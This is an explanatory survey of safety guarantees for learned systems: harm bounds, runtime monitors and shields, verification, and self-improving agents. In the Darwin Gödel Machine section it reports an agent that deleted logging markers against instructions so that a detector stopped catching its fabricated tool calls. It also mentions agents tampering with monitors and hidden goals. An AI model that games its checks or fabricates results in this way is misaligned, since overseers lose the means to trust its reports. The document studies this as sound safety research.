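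By the theorem, if the true theory had probability p before any data arrived, and α < δp, then the true theory remains credible forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever it is credible, the most pessimistic credible theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one. If the road really is icy, and the car's initial probability of ice was 10%, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.5%.

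The proof follows the inverse of the true theory's probability. After an observation z, the theory's probability is p × P*(z)/M(z), where P*(z) is the probability that the true theory gave to z, and M(z) is the average over all theories. The expected value of the inverse is therefore

Σ P*(z) × M(z)/(p × P*(z)) = (1/p) × Σ M(z) ≤ 1/p,

summing over the observations that are possible under the true theory. So the inverse never increases on average. In the example it starts at 10, and a positive quantity that doesn't increase on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The probability of the icy theory therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to 0.5%. This works even if each observation depends on earlier ones, as it does when the system's own actions affect what it sees. Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler bound for independent observations,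 but it holds only after "enough" data and the theorem doesn't reveal how much that is.

They tested the guardrails on a simulated ten-armed gambling machine that explodes if a reward is too high. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. For values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the theories.

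Overcaution gets worse as the set of theories grows. A theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down might start with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. If the guardrail had to account for theories this improbable, it would have to account for almost any theory that predicts harm and that the data hadn't refuted. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with the difficulty of calculating the probabilities.

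In practice, a neural network would have to approximate those probabilities, and it might acquire a goal of its own during training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address this danger. Their proposed predictor estimates how probable statements are, and its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. Under certain conditions, they prove that

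P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

They group randomly initialised predictors by fit to the training objective and define R as the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the case for safety rests on whether C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users only if its guardrail misjudges 100 turns of conversation with each of them, which makes 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all of them. They note that the theorem doesn't assume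 independence. That assumption would be a poor one, because a single blind spot, such as a failure to see that flattery can be harmful, could cause every error. If the errors always occurred together, 1% of predictors would make all 10,000.

Experiments could show that R is too large, but not that it is small. LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, calls the argument "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee" in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The theorem doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor, though Bengio says in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics can be used to construct an agent with these guarantees.

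### When the truth is not among the theories

The 2024 harm bound requires the true theory to have a non-zero prior probability. If the true theory isn't among those considered, p is zero and no α is small enough for the bound to hold. This is the most serious objection to the bound, because any theory a computer can handle leaves out most of the world.

Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data, the probability then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But the closest theory can still be dangerous. For the car that drove equally often on dry and wet roads, it was a single deceleration of about 4 m/s². After 1,000 measurements, even the most pessimistic credible theory would predict that the car can stop from 20 m/s in about 51 metres, 16 fewer than it needs on a wet road. More data made the guardrail less safe, because a theory of 3 m/s² was still credible after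 the first few measurements and would have protected the car.

A PAC bound avoids this failure because it doesn't require any of the models to be true. If engineers tested the rule "start braking at 51 metres" on a random sample of these trips, it would fail on about half of them, and the bound would reflect that. But the PAC bound also fails on the first icy day, because its sample came from roads without ice.

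False assumptions can also make bad behaviour persist. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses an AI agent that chooses between honesty and flattery while learning with a model that cannot represent its situation correctly. It proves that making honesty more rewarding than flattery isn't always enough to make the agent honest.

The simplest remedy is to add theories, such as one in which the road changes between trips, but this fixes only the problems that somebody has thought of. *Infra-Bayesianism* goes further by letting a hypothesis be a set of possibilities without probabilities, such as "the deceleration is somewhere between 1 and 6 m/s²". The agent chooses the action with the best worst case, which for this hypothesis means leaving 200 metres. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents what it describes as the first working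 version for learning agents. This version handles only problems with finitely many outcomes in which actions don't change the agent's situation. A broad set is more likely than an exact theory to contain the truth, but somebody still has to make it broad enough, and planning for the worst case again makes the car slower.

Other researchers try to make an agent recognise that its theories may have stopped working. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a Bayesian agent that stops its reward-seeking policy from acting when its forecast of future reward falls low enough. The paper proves that this happens in certain situations it interprets as "unknown unknowns". But no program can always decide whether the forecast is low enough, so a real system could only approximate this check.

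Engineers can also monitor how far measurements deviate from the forecast, as they do with the Kalman filter. For the car with only two earlier measurements, a reading of 1 m/s² on ice is about 2.4 standard deviations from the forecast, and many alarms would not go off at that level. The reading also arrives only once the car is braking on the ice.

In their later paper, Bengio and colleagues define danger by what a perfect Bayesian reasoner would expect from the available data, rather than by what actually happens. This lets them study hidden goals separately from ignorance. They acknowledge that this does not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the hazards. Whoever approves the system would have to answer that question.

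### Results from a producer nobody trusts

The guarantees so far also assume that someone followed the procedure honestly. A customer who buys a trained model can't tell whether the supplier trained on the test data or tried a hundred candidates and reported only one. *Interactive proofs* address this by letting a verifier question a more powerful prover. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no strategy gives a dishonest prover more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

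*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, applies this to learning. Suppose a supplier claims that its braking rule has an error rate of 11%, and that no rule of the form "brake if the distance is below c" does much better. The customer can check the 11% with a modest test. Checking the rest of the claim might seem to require repeating the learning.

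But the supplier can point to two groups of drives, each 10% of the total. In the first, the obstacle was 30 metres away and the car was slow enough not to need its brakes. In the second, the obstacle was 50 metres away and the car was fast enough to need them. If c is above 30, the rule is wrong about the first group, and if c is 30 or below, it is wrong about the second. Every such rule therefore has an error rate of at least 10%, and the customer can confirm this just by checking how common the two groups are.

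Goldwasser and colleagues proved that verification needs far fewer examples than learning for some types of model, but almost as many for others. The customer's guarantee also allows a stated error and covers only one distribution of examples, as other PAC guarantees do.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), by Noga Amit and colleagues, provides a guarantee for individual answers. The model gives an answer and then has to convince a fixed verifier that it is correct. Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers in this way. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and the model can support it with the equation

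3 × 30 − 1 × 84 = 6.

The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. This check doesn't depend on the network, its training or the distribution of questions, which affect only how often the model can prove its answer. If it can't, the user gets no answer, but a wrong answer never passes.

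Checking each answer gives a much stronger guarantee than a low average error rate, and distribution shift can't break it. It requires a precise definition of a correct answer and a practical way to check one. Mathematics and some programming tasks have both, while medical advice has neither. A car's controller could attach a calculation to each decision, showing that the car can still stop if the brakes deliver at least 3 m/s². A simple checker could confirm the arithmetic every tenth of a second, but this wouldn't establish whether the road is too icy for the brakes to achieve that deceleration.

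## Can verified limits make an unverified learner acceptable?

A car's controller rarely has to choose the best possible action, but it must never put the car in a position where it can't stop in time. Engineers can therefore leave the learned controller unverified and place a small verified program between it and the brakes. The program overrides any command that would put the car in such a position. Control engineers have used this approach for decades, and the gatekeeper in the guaranteed safe AI proposal extends it to AI in general.

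### Using a component nobody can verify

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose programmers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange a list, without adding, deleting or changing any item, and then check whether the result is in order. For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while bubble sort, the slow method, can take 499,500. If the fast program gets the order wrong or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list. The result is always correct, and would be even if a person did the fast sorting by hand.

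Commands to a machine are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. The *Simplex architecture* checks only whether the machine could still recover after carrying it out. A runtime monitor switches between an advanced controller, which may be a neural network, and a simple, trusted fallback controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback need not do the same job as the advanced controller. A car's fallback, for example, may only need to stop the car.

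Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight software is complex, so the aircraft should stay within conditions that a simpler second controller can handle. Boeing based that second controller on the 747's, which had flown for over 25 years and which Sha counts as simple because engineers understand it well. Much of the trust in the fallback therefore comes from the 747 controller's record, which is empirical validation.

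### The switching rule for the car

Suppose the network is in control for one more time step of length ε and accelerates at a rate A. The car travels vε + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε. It can still stop before an obstacle at distance d if

d − vε − Aε²/2 ≥ (v + Aε)²/(2b).

Multiplying by 2b and rearranging gives

2bd ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv),

which is the rule that Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use for a car approaching a stop sign. The monitor allows the acceleration if the inequality holds, and otherwise the car brakes.

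At 20 m/s, with brakes that slow it at 5 m/s² and a controller that decides ten times a second, the car may keep its speed if the obstacle is at least 42 metres away. To accelerate at 2 m/s², it needs 42.8 metres. Under this rule, the car that braked 39 metres from the obstacle, one metre too late, would have braked at 41 metres.

The safety proof is an induction over time steps. At the first step, the car can stop. If the monitor permits an action, the inequality guarantees that the car can still stop one step later. If the monitor rejects the action, the car brakes, which keeps its margin constant. So the car can always stop, whatever the network proposes. Nobody has to understand the network, because the proof doesn't involve it. The limit requires only two metres of extra distance.

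### Shields for reinforcement learning

A car trained by reinforcement learning may have to crash many times before it learns to avoid crashing. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, prevent this with a *shield* that works both during training and in use. The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it.

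A program computes the shield by solving a game between the controller and its environment. It assumes the environment will do the worst thing the world model allows, and finds every state from which the controller can avoid a violation forever. The shield permits an action only if the action is certain to lead to one of those states.

One of their examples is a tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. If the valve opens at 94 litres, 6 more could flow in before it is allowed to close, so the shield blocks opening above 93. Closing the valve at 3 litres could empty the tank, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4. The learner only has to learn how to save energy within these limits.

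The researchers also tried shields on robots in small grid worlds, a simulated car and the video game Seaquest. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielding didn't reduce the score in Seaquest, and it made learning faster in most of the other tasks. These were simulations with simple rules, and the grid-world shields used an exact model of the grid worlds.

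The learner can come to depend on its shield. If it receives the normal reward after the shield corrects an unsafe action, training doesn't discourage it from proposing that action again. In one grid world, learners penalised for such proposals ended up with worse routes. Fulton and colleagues found that penalties in another game reduced performance and didn't steer the learner away from unsafe states. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training.

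### Limits derived from a proof about physics

A finite game suits a tank with a few hundred states better than a car with continuously changing speed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) instead starts from a computer-checked proof about equations of motion. A tool derives two monitors from the proof. One checks whether the proof covers a proposed action, and the other checks whether the last movement matched the equations. As long as the movement matches, the learner can choose only actions that the proof covers. Once it doesn't, the learner may choose any action, because the proof no longer shows which ones are safe.

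They tested this in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which a car must follow another without hitting it or losing it. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned controllers from 12,848 starting situations:

| Training | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| With proved limits | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without limits | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The limits prevented every crash, as the theorem guarantees. But according to the paper's table, cars with limits fell behind over five times as often as cars without them, losing the leading car from 96% of the starting situations. The paper's text contradicts the table by claiming that cars with limits fell behind less often. Always increasing the distance is safe under this specification. Both learners were very basic, so a better one might do more within the same limits, but the proof can't ensure that.

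The researchers then made the model slightly wrong by shifting the car's relative position without warning, with a probability of 5%. After the same amount of training, the controller with limits crashed from 5 starting situations, compared with 10,561 for the one without. This result is encouraging for small, occasional errors, though the theorem no longer covers them.

### Several models at once

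*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) handles uncertainty about the correct model by starting with several models, each with its own proof and monitors. The method discards any model that an observation contradicts and allows the learner to take only actions that are safe under all the remaining models.

Suppose a car has three models of its braking, in which it might decelerate at 5, 3 or 1 m/s², depending on the road. At 20 m/s, the car must initially allow 202 metres to stop before an obstacle, in case the road is icy. If it brakes briefly while the road ahead is clear and measures a deceleration of 5 m/s², accurate to within 0.5, it can rule out the other two models and reduce that distance to 42 metres. One version of the algorithm favours such informative actions, provided they are safe under all the remaining models.

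They prove that the system never violates its specification if the true model is in the initial set. Observations can't contradict the true model, so it is never ruled out, and every action the system takes is safe under it. In a cruise-control simulation with an unknown error in the car's acceleration, the new method had no safety violations over 1,000 training episodes, while their earlier method crashed 204 times. The new method also earned more reward. They translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the proof didn't cover the program they ran.

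The theorem requires one model to be true for the whole run. If the car discards the icy model on a dry road and then turns onto ice, none of the three models was true throughout, and the 42-metre limit is far too short. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models when the car changes tasks, such as from a junction to a pedestrian crossing. This works only if the system can tell when to restore them. Learned confidence bands have the same weakness.

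### Tests on real machines

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a safety filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. The filter uses *control barrier functions*, which turn a safety margin like the car's m into a limit on each command. According to the paper, the filter completed all 14 test points during a week of flying, including attempts by the pilot to break the safety limits.

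The tests used a human pilot instead of a learner, but the filter's guarantee shouldn't depend on where commands come from. Fourteen test points are very little evidence about any source of commands. They are more useful for checking that the model of the aircraft was accurate enough under the conditions of those flights.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) used a learned controller trained to imitate examples of a robot following a path. They report that Simplex kept the system safe when they injected faults, and that it protected the learned controller. Their experiments ranged from simple simulations to a physical robot. Path-following is a much simpler task than driving in traffic, but the results show that the method can work outside a simulator.

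### What the limits cost

A monitor must hand control to the fallback at the edge of the region from which the fallback has been proved able to recover. If this proven region is smaller than the real one, the learner loses freedom for no gain in safety, as when a car must assume weak brakes even on a dry road. Jäger and colleagues reduce this loss by preparing several fallbacks and calculating their safe regions for the current conditions.

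The loss can be large. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) compares methods on several simulated tasks. In the task called cartpole2, they did as follows:

| Method | Average reward | Observed probability of staying safe |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's shield | 30.7 | 100% |
| CPO, which learns under a constraint | 152 | 98% |
| PPO-Lag, which penalises violations | 171 | 81% |

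The shield's theorem guarantees at least 98% safety. CPO reached this level in the tests and earned five times the shield's reward, but it has no comparable guarantee. On cartpole, an easier task, the shield did not reduce the reward, and both methods earned 200 with perfect safety. On a third task, a simulated hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the learner never had control and the fallback produced the perfect safety record.

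Limits can also improve performance, because a crash ends the run. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a small racing car that, without a filter, crashed in all 30 runs after an average of 36 metres. With the filter, it never crashed and covered 187 metres.

Training the filter too, without verifying it, might save effort, but such a filter can fail often. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) tested one that kept only 46.4% of 1,000 simulated runs safe. A filter that fails this often adds another unverified component without solving the original problem.

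Limits interfere less with a learned module when they apply only where necessary. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) uses a verifier to identify states in which the module's actions are provably safe, and the shield leaves those actions alone. In the tests, the robots had no safety violations and the shield rarely overrode them. Where network verifiers can analyze the learned module, they can therefore reduce this interference as well as provide proofs of their own.

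### Cars and drones

The guarantee depends on four conditions:

- The world model allows everything that can actually happen.
- The monitor can observe the state that its rule refers to.
- The fallback is safe from every state that the rule permits.
- A computer can check the specification before the next action.

A car meets the last condition easily, since the braking rule takes only a few multiplications to compute. It usually meets the third as well, because it can stop. But stopping on a railway crossing is dangerous, so the monitor must keep the car from entering until there is room on the other side.

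Other road users make the world model harder to get right. *SanDRA* (2025) lets a language model suggest driving manoeuvres in order of preference, and a verified procedure picks the first one that is safe. The procedure also keeps a plan ready for reaching a state that stays safe indefinitely. Its predictions cover what others may legally do, with allowances for measurement and modelling errors, so a driver who runs a red light could fall outside them. Including every illegal manoeuvre would strengthen the guarantee, but the car might then hardly be able to move in heavy traffic.

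The car's biggest problem is probably observing the state. As Fulton and colleagues point out, a real car has to find a stop sign in camera images rather than receive its position as an input. If it misses the sign, the monitor applies a correct rule to the wrong distance. A rule against passing a stopped school bus also can't help if a remote worker misreports the bus's signals, as happened with the Waymo in Austin.

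A second copy of the same vision network would tend to miss the same sign. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which extends the Simplex idea to perception, therefore favours components that use different algorithms or sensors. The shield also doesn't need to recognise everything the learner recognises. In the video game that Fulton and colleagues studied, it had to locate the car and the coyote that threatened the player, but not the bird seed that earned points. A car's monitor may need to detect only that something solid is ahead, which radar can often do without identifying the object.

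A drone has no equally simple fallback. It may be able to hover, but only until its battery runs out, and landing at once could injure someone below. A useful switching rule would let the learner continue only if the drone could still reach a safe landing site after the next step. Suppose the nearest site is 6 kilometres away and the drone flies at 15 m/s. Getting there takes 400 seconds in still air, 600 against a 5 m/s wind and 1,200 against a 10 m/s wind, so the proof depends on how much wind the model allows for. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing runtime checks mostly concern collisions and individual manoeuvres, not whether a vehicle has enough resources left to finish its mission. For a drone far from a landing site, running out of battery is also a safety failure.

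A broken propeller can also make the design fail, because it changes how the drone responds to both the learner and the fallback. Engineers can model such faults and prove that a special fallback handles them, but only for faults they foresee.

### Language-model agents

A general-purpose language-model agent that reads email, runs programs and makes payments fails most of these conditions. Stopping is not always a safe fallback, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave neither copy complete. No fallback can make people forget an email they have read. The monitor therefore has to judge every such action in advance, which requires a model of how people will respond.

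Writing the specification is just as difficult. Even for driving, translating vague safety rules from ordinary language into logic that a program can check is a major hurdle, according to *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025). A second language model could monitor whether the agent follows the rules, but it would be another unverified learner and might misread the rules or invent facts. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proposes aiming for statistical guarantees instead, partly because some of the properties people want from learned systems conflict.

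Sha requires that faults in the complex component can't corrupt the simple one. This is easy to arrange for the car, because its network only outputs driving commands. But an agent that can run programs on the same computer as its monitor might change the monitor, by accident or otherwise, so the monitor needs a separate machine or equally strong isolation.

Verified limits can still work for narrow parts of an agent's job. Suppose a company lets its agent spend at most £100 a day. A small program on the payment server adds up the day's payments and refuses any that would take the total above £100. The program can check the total instantly from its own records, and refusing a payment is usually safe. The limit holds for any language model, even if the agent tries to get around it, as long as the agent has no other way to pay.

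This guarantees nothing about what the agent buys or whether it persuades an employee to pay a larger bill by hand. The company could reduce some of these risks by approving a list of suppliers and forbidding the agent to send messages, but this would make the agent much less useful. The limits would then justify using it for tasks where the worst action they permit is tolerable. The company would still have to rely on tests for the messages and advice that make a general-purpose agent valuable.

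## May a system go on learning after it has been accepted?

If a company has proven that a separate server enforces its agent's spending limit, the proof still holds after the agent is retrained, because it doesn't depend on the agent's behavior. The company's tests of the agent's messages and advice apply only to the version tested. Approving a frozen system therefore doesn't approve later versions, yet most developers want to update their systems to fix faults and keep up with a changing world.

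### What an update can undo

Suppose a car's learned controller has a single parameter c and outputs "brake" whenever d ≤ cv², where d is the distance to an obstacle and v is the car's speed. With brakes that deliver 5 m/s², the stopping distance is v²/10, so the controller outputs "brake" everywhere within that distance if c is at least 0.1. Engineers prove this and approve the car with c = 0.105. The car then goes on learning from drivers who brake late, and c falls to 0.095. At 20 m/s it now starts to brake 38 metres from an obstacle but needs 40 metres to stop. The proof is still correct for the controller the engineers approved, but it does not cover the updated one.

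With one parameter, engineers can see that the proof holds for every c of 0.1 or more, so they could let the car learn freely within that range. Such a range is much harder to find for a network with millions of parameters, because an update that helps on snow can also change the output on dry roads.

A developer who tests only what an update was meant to fix can miss the damage it does elsewhere. Suppose an agent fails 10% of its tasks and an update fixes half of those failures, a gain of 5 percentage points. If the new version also fails 6% of the tasks that the old one handled, it loses 5.4 points and is worse overall. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, turn this into a condition for accepting changes to a *harness*, the prompts, tools and other code around a language model. If the old version fails a fraction Z of tasks, and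 its results on the tasks it used to handle change by at most δ on average, the update is an improvement whenever

gain from the failed tasks > (1 − Z) × δ.

In the example the right side is 0.9 × 6%, or 5.4 points, so a gain of 5 points isn't enough.

### A machine that proves its own improvements

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the strictest answer, describing a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program starts with an ordinary learner, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. Its proofs begin from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function to maximise, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

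The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now leads to higher utility than leaving the code as it is. It can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or by applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so every step is valid. Once the searcher finds such a proof, the machine switches to the new program, which may replace any part of the code, including the searcher.

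The value of leaving the code alone includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. Suppose rewrite A would earn 10 extra points a day from today but rule out rewrite B, which the searcher would otherwise find tomorrow and which would earn 20 a day. Over a year, A is worth 3,650 points and waiting for B is worth 7,280. The claim that A beats waiting is false, so the searcher can't prove it from true axioms. Schmidhuber therefore calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal, relative to the axioms, the available resources and the initial method of searching for proofs.

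As with any proof about the world, the result is only as reliable as the axioms, which might include the false assumption that a car can brake at 5 m/s² even on ice.

Useful proofs are also hard to find. Generating all possible proofs in order of length takes exponential time. With ten options at each step, there are 10²⁰ candidates of 20 steps. Schmidhuber's searcher instead tries short programs that write proofs, which helps when a long proof follows a simple pattern. Even so, Gödel's theorem implies that the machine must ignore some real improvements because it can't prove from its axioms that they are improvements.

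For learned systems, a greater difficulty is that nobody knows suitable axioms. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a tool to a programming agent. A tool that runs tests should help, but its effect depends on how the underlying language model was trained, and a tool that suits one set-up can confuse the agent in another. Proofs can be about probabilities, so uncertainty alone doesn't rule them out. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, say the difficulty is in obtaining the required model and proof for changes to a complex learning system.

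### The Löbian obstacle

Another problem arises when the system to be approved is itself a prover. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It could build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't check the successor's future proofs one by one, because finding them is the successor's job. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, consider the extreme case, in which the future versions are far more intelligent than the agent that has to reason about them. The agent therefore needs a general principle: for every statement S,

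if T proves S, then S is true.

No consistent system T that is rich enough for arithmetic can prove the principle "if T proves S, then S" for every statement S. If S is the false statement "0 = 1", the principle amounts to the claim that T never proves "0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. Gödel showed that T can't prove its own consistency. The logician Martin Löb generalised this in 1955 by showing that T can prove the principle only for statements it can already prove, so the agent can't use the principle to avoid the work of proving S itself.

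An agent with axioms stronger than T can verify a successor that uses T. But that successor can verify only agents with axioms weaker than T, so a series of a hundred systems allows a hundred generations, each with weaker axioms than the one before.

The obstacle rules out blanket approval of an equally strong successor's proofs, but engineers can still prove a particular fact about a particular change. They can check that a new c is at least 0.1, for example, whether or not they trust the program that proposed it. If a fixed outside checker examines every proof, nobody has to rely on the successor's own checks. Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the problem too. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to them, and sketches conditions under which idealised agents of this kind keep their properties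 over time. For today's systems, the missing axioms are a much more immediate limit than Löb's theorem.

Engineers can also ask for less than a proof of benefit. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in verification and language models makes it worth requiring a proof about the system's properties with every self-modification. Proving that the new code still refuses payments above £100 a day is much easier than proving that it earns more money. Such proofs become more valuable as changes accumulate. If human reviewers miss a serious fault once in 10,000 changes, a system that changes itself 100,000 times will acquire about ten such faults.

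### Tests in place of proofs

Zhang and colleagues kept the self-rewriting program but replaced the proofs with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one programming agent, made up of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a short Python program that lets the model run commands and edit files. Only the program changes, not the model's parameters. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The model uses the logs of that agent's test runs to propose a new feature, then writes it into the agent's own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The agents can't change the procedure that maintains the archive and picks parents.

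After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 20.0%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. One change let agents replace a single passage instead of overwriting a whole file. Another had them make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

Much of this gain is probably real. When both programs used the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of the original model, the final program solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting program. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent, although nobody had tuned it for that test. The agent developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%, which is weak evidence because the difference could be chance.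 OpenAI's finding that models remember some SWE-bench solutions casts doubt on the absolute scores, but memory alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between two programs that use the same model.

The archive accepts agents that score worse than their parents. Two such drops occurred on the way to the best agent, and a version of the system that always built on its latest agent did worse. Accepting these agents helps the search, but a customer who received each new agent as an automatic update would also have received the worse ones. Developers can let a system explore widely if they apply a stricter test before anyone relies on the result.

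A further experiment produced a clear case of gaming. The language model sometimes made up a tool call and its result, such as a report that all the tests had passed. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's program log a special marker with every real tool call, then searched the model's text for imitations of the marker. They ran the system for 150 rounds with a score that rose as the made-up calls decreased. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers from the log, despite an instruction not to change them. The model still made up tool calls, but the detector could no longer find them. Another agent reached 1.67 with a partial but genuine solution.

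Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code, and gaming was more frequent when they left it visible. But the score depended on markers in code that the agent could still edit. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) recommends keeping all safeguards outside the harness and reviewing the evolved code before use, since an agent might also remove safety restrictions written into the harness.

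*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, which the agent's own score may not predict. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents rewrite the procedure that produces their future modifications. This may speed up improvement, but it leaves less fixed code for anyone to approve once and rely on afterwards.

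### Limiting errors over a system's lifetime

Like a team that keeps retrying a Seldonian test, a developer who tests enough updates will eventually accept a bad one by luck. Wu and colleagues control this risk with a budget for the system's whole life. Let δ be the acceptable probability of ever adopting an update that is no better than the version it replaces. The kth test may then accept such an update with a probability of at most

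αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)).

With δ = 5%, this allows 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. Because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel and the total never exceeds δ, however many tests there are. The guarantee requires developers to fix each candidate before drawing fresh test cases for it. It also requires that the system be unable to alter the evaluator, the test data or the count of tests already used. A separate argument must justify any change to those parts.

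In a short trial, they applied the rule to an image classifier. Each test used 25,000 random draws from a reserved set of images. The first update was right on 3,941 draws that the old version got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the old version got right, so the rule accepted it. On separate images, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. A second update had looked 0.4 points better during development, but in the test it fixed 401 errors and introduced 405, so the rule rejected it. These two decisions show that the procedure works in practice, but they can't confirm its error rate.

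In one simulation, a system repeatedly adjusted a setting in a numerical program. When it adopted any change that looked better on eight test cases, it accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. With the lifetime budget, it made no such errors, but testing used about nine times as many cases. A plain 5% test of each change also led to no errors and used slightly fewer cases than the budget. Careful testing of each change was clearly worthwhile in this simulation, but the lifetime guarantee added little. In other simulations, the budget prevented more errors than the plain test, but almost all of these errors involved changes that had no effect, and final performance was lower with the budget.

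The budget also makes good updates harder to accept over time. In one of these settings, an update with a modest real gain had a 29% chance of passing at the 5% level and a 5% chance at the level allowed for the tenth test. More evidence helps, but small gains require far more of it. One of Wu and colleagues' formulas gives about 3,700 comparisons for a 90% chance of confirming a ten-point gain on the tenth test, and about 370,000 for a one-point gain. They also prove that if the strength of the evidence for each test has a fixed limit, the expected number of accepted updates is finite, so a system with a lifetime guarantee eventually stops learning.

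Cai and colleagues found a ceiling of another kind. Their main rule estimates the gain on failed tasks and the change on tasks the system already handles, then treats the whole permitted change as a possible loss. It can't confirm any improvement once the average score reaches

1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε,

where ε is the total measurement error. With Z = 8%, δ = 5% and ε = 3%, the ceiling is 92.4%. Above that, too little remains to be gained to outweigh the losses that the rule has to allow for. An alternative rule, which measures each update's actual losses, can go higher, but confirming ever smaller gains can require ever more testing.

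Results from real agents are still modest. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) combined a lifetime error budget with several methods for checking and repairing an agent's work. Out of 52 SWE-bench tasks, the number solved rose from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. With so few tasks, chance could account for much of either gain. Sengupta also notes that such a gate can only select among behaviours the frozen model already produces.

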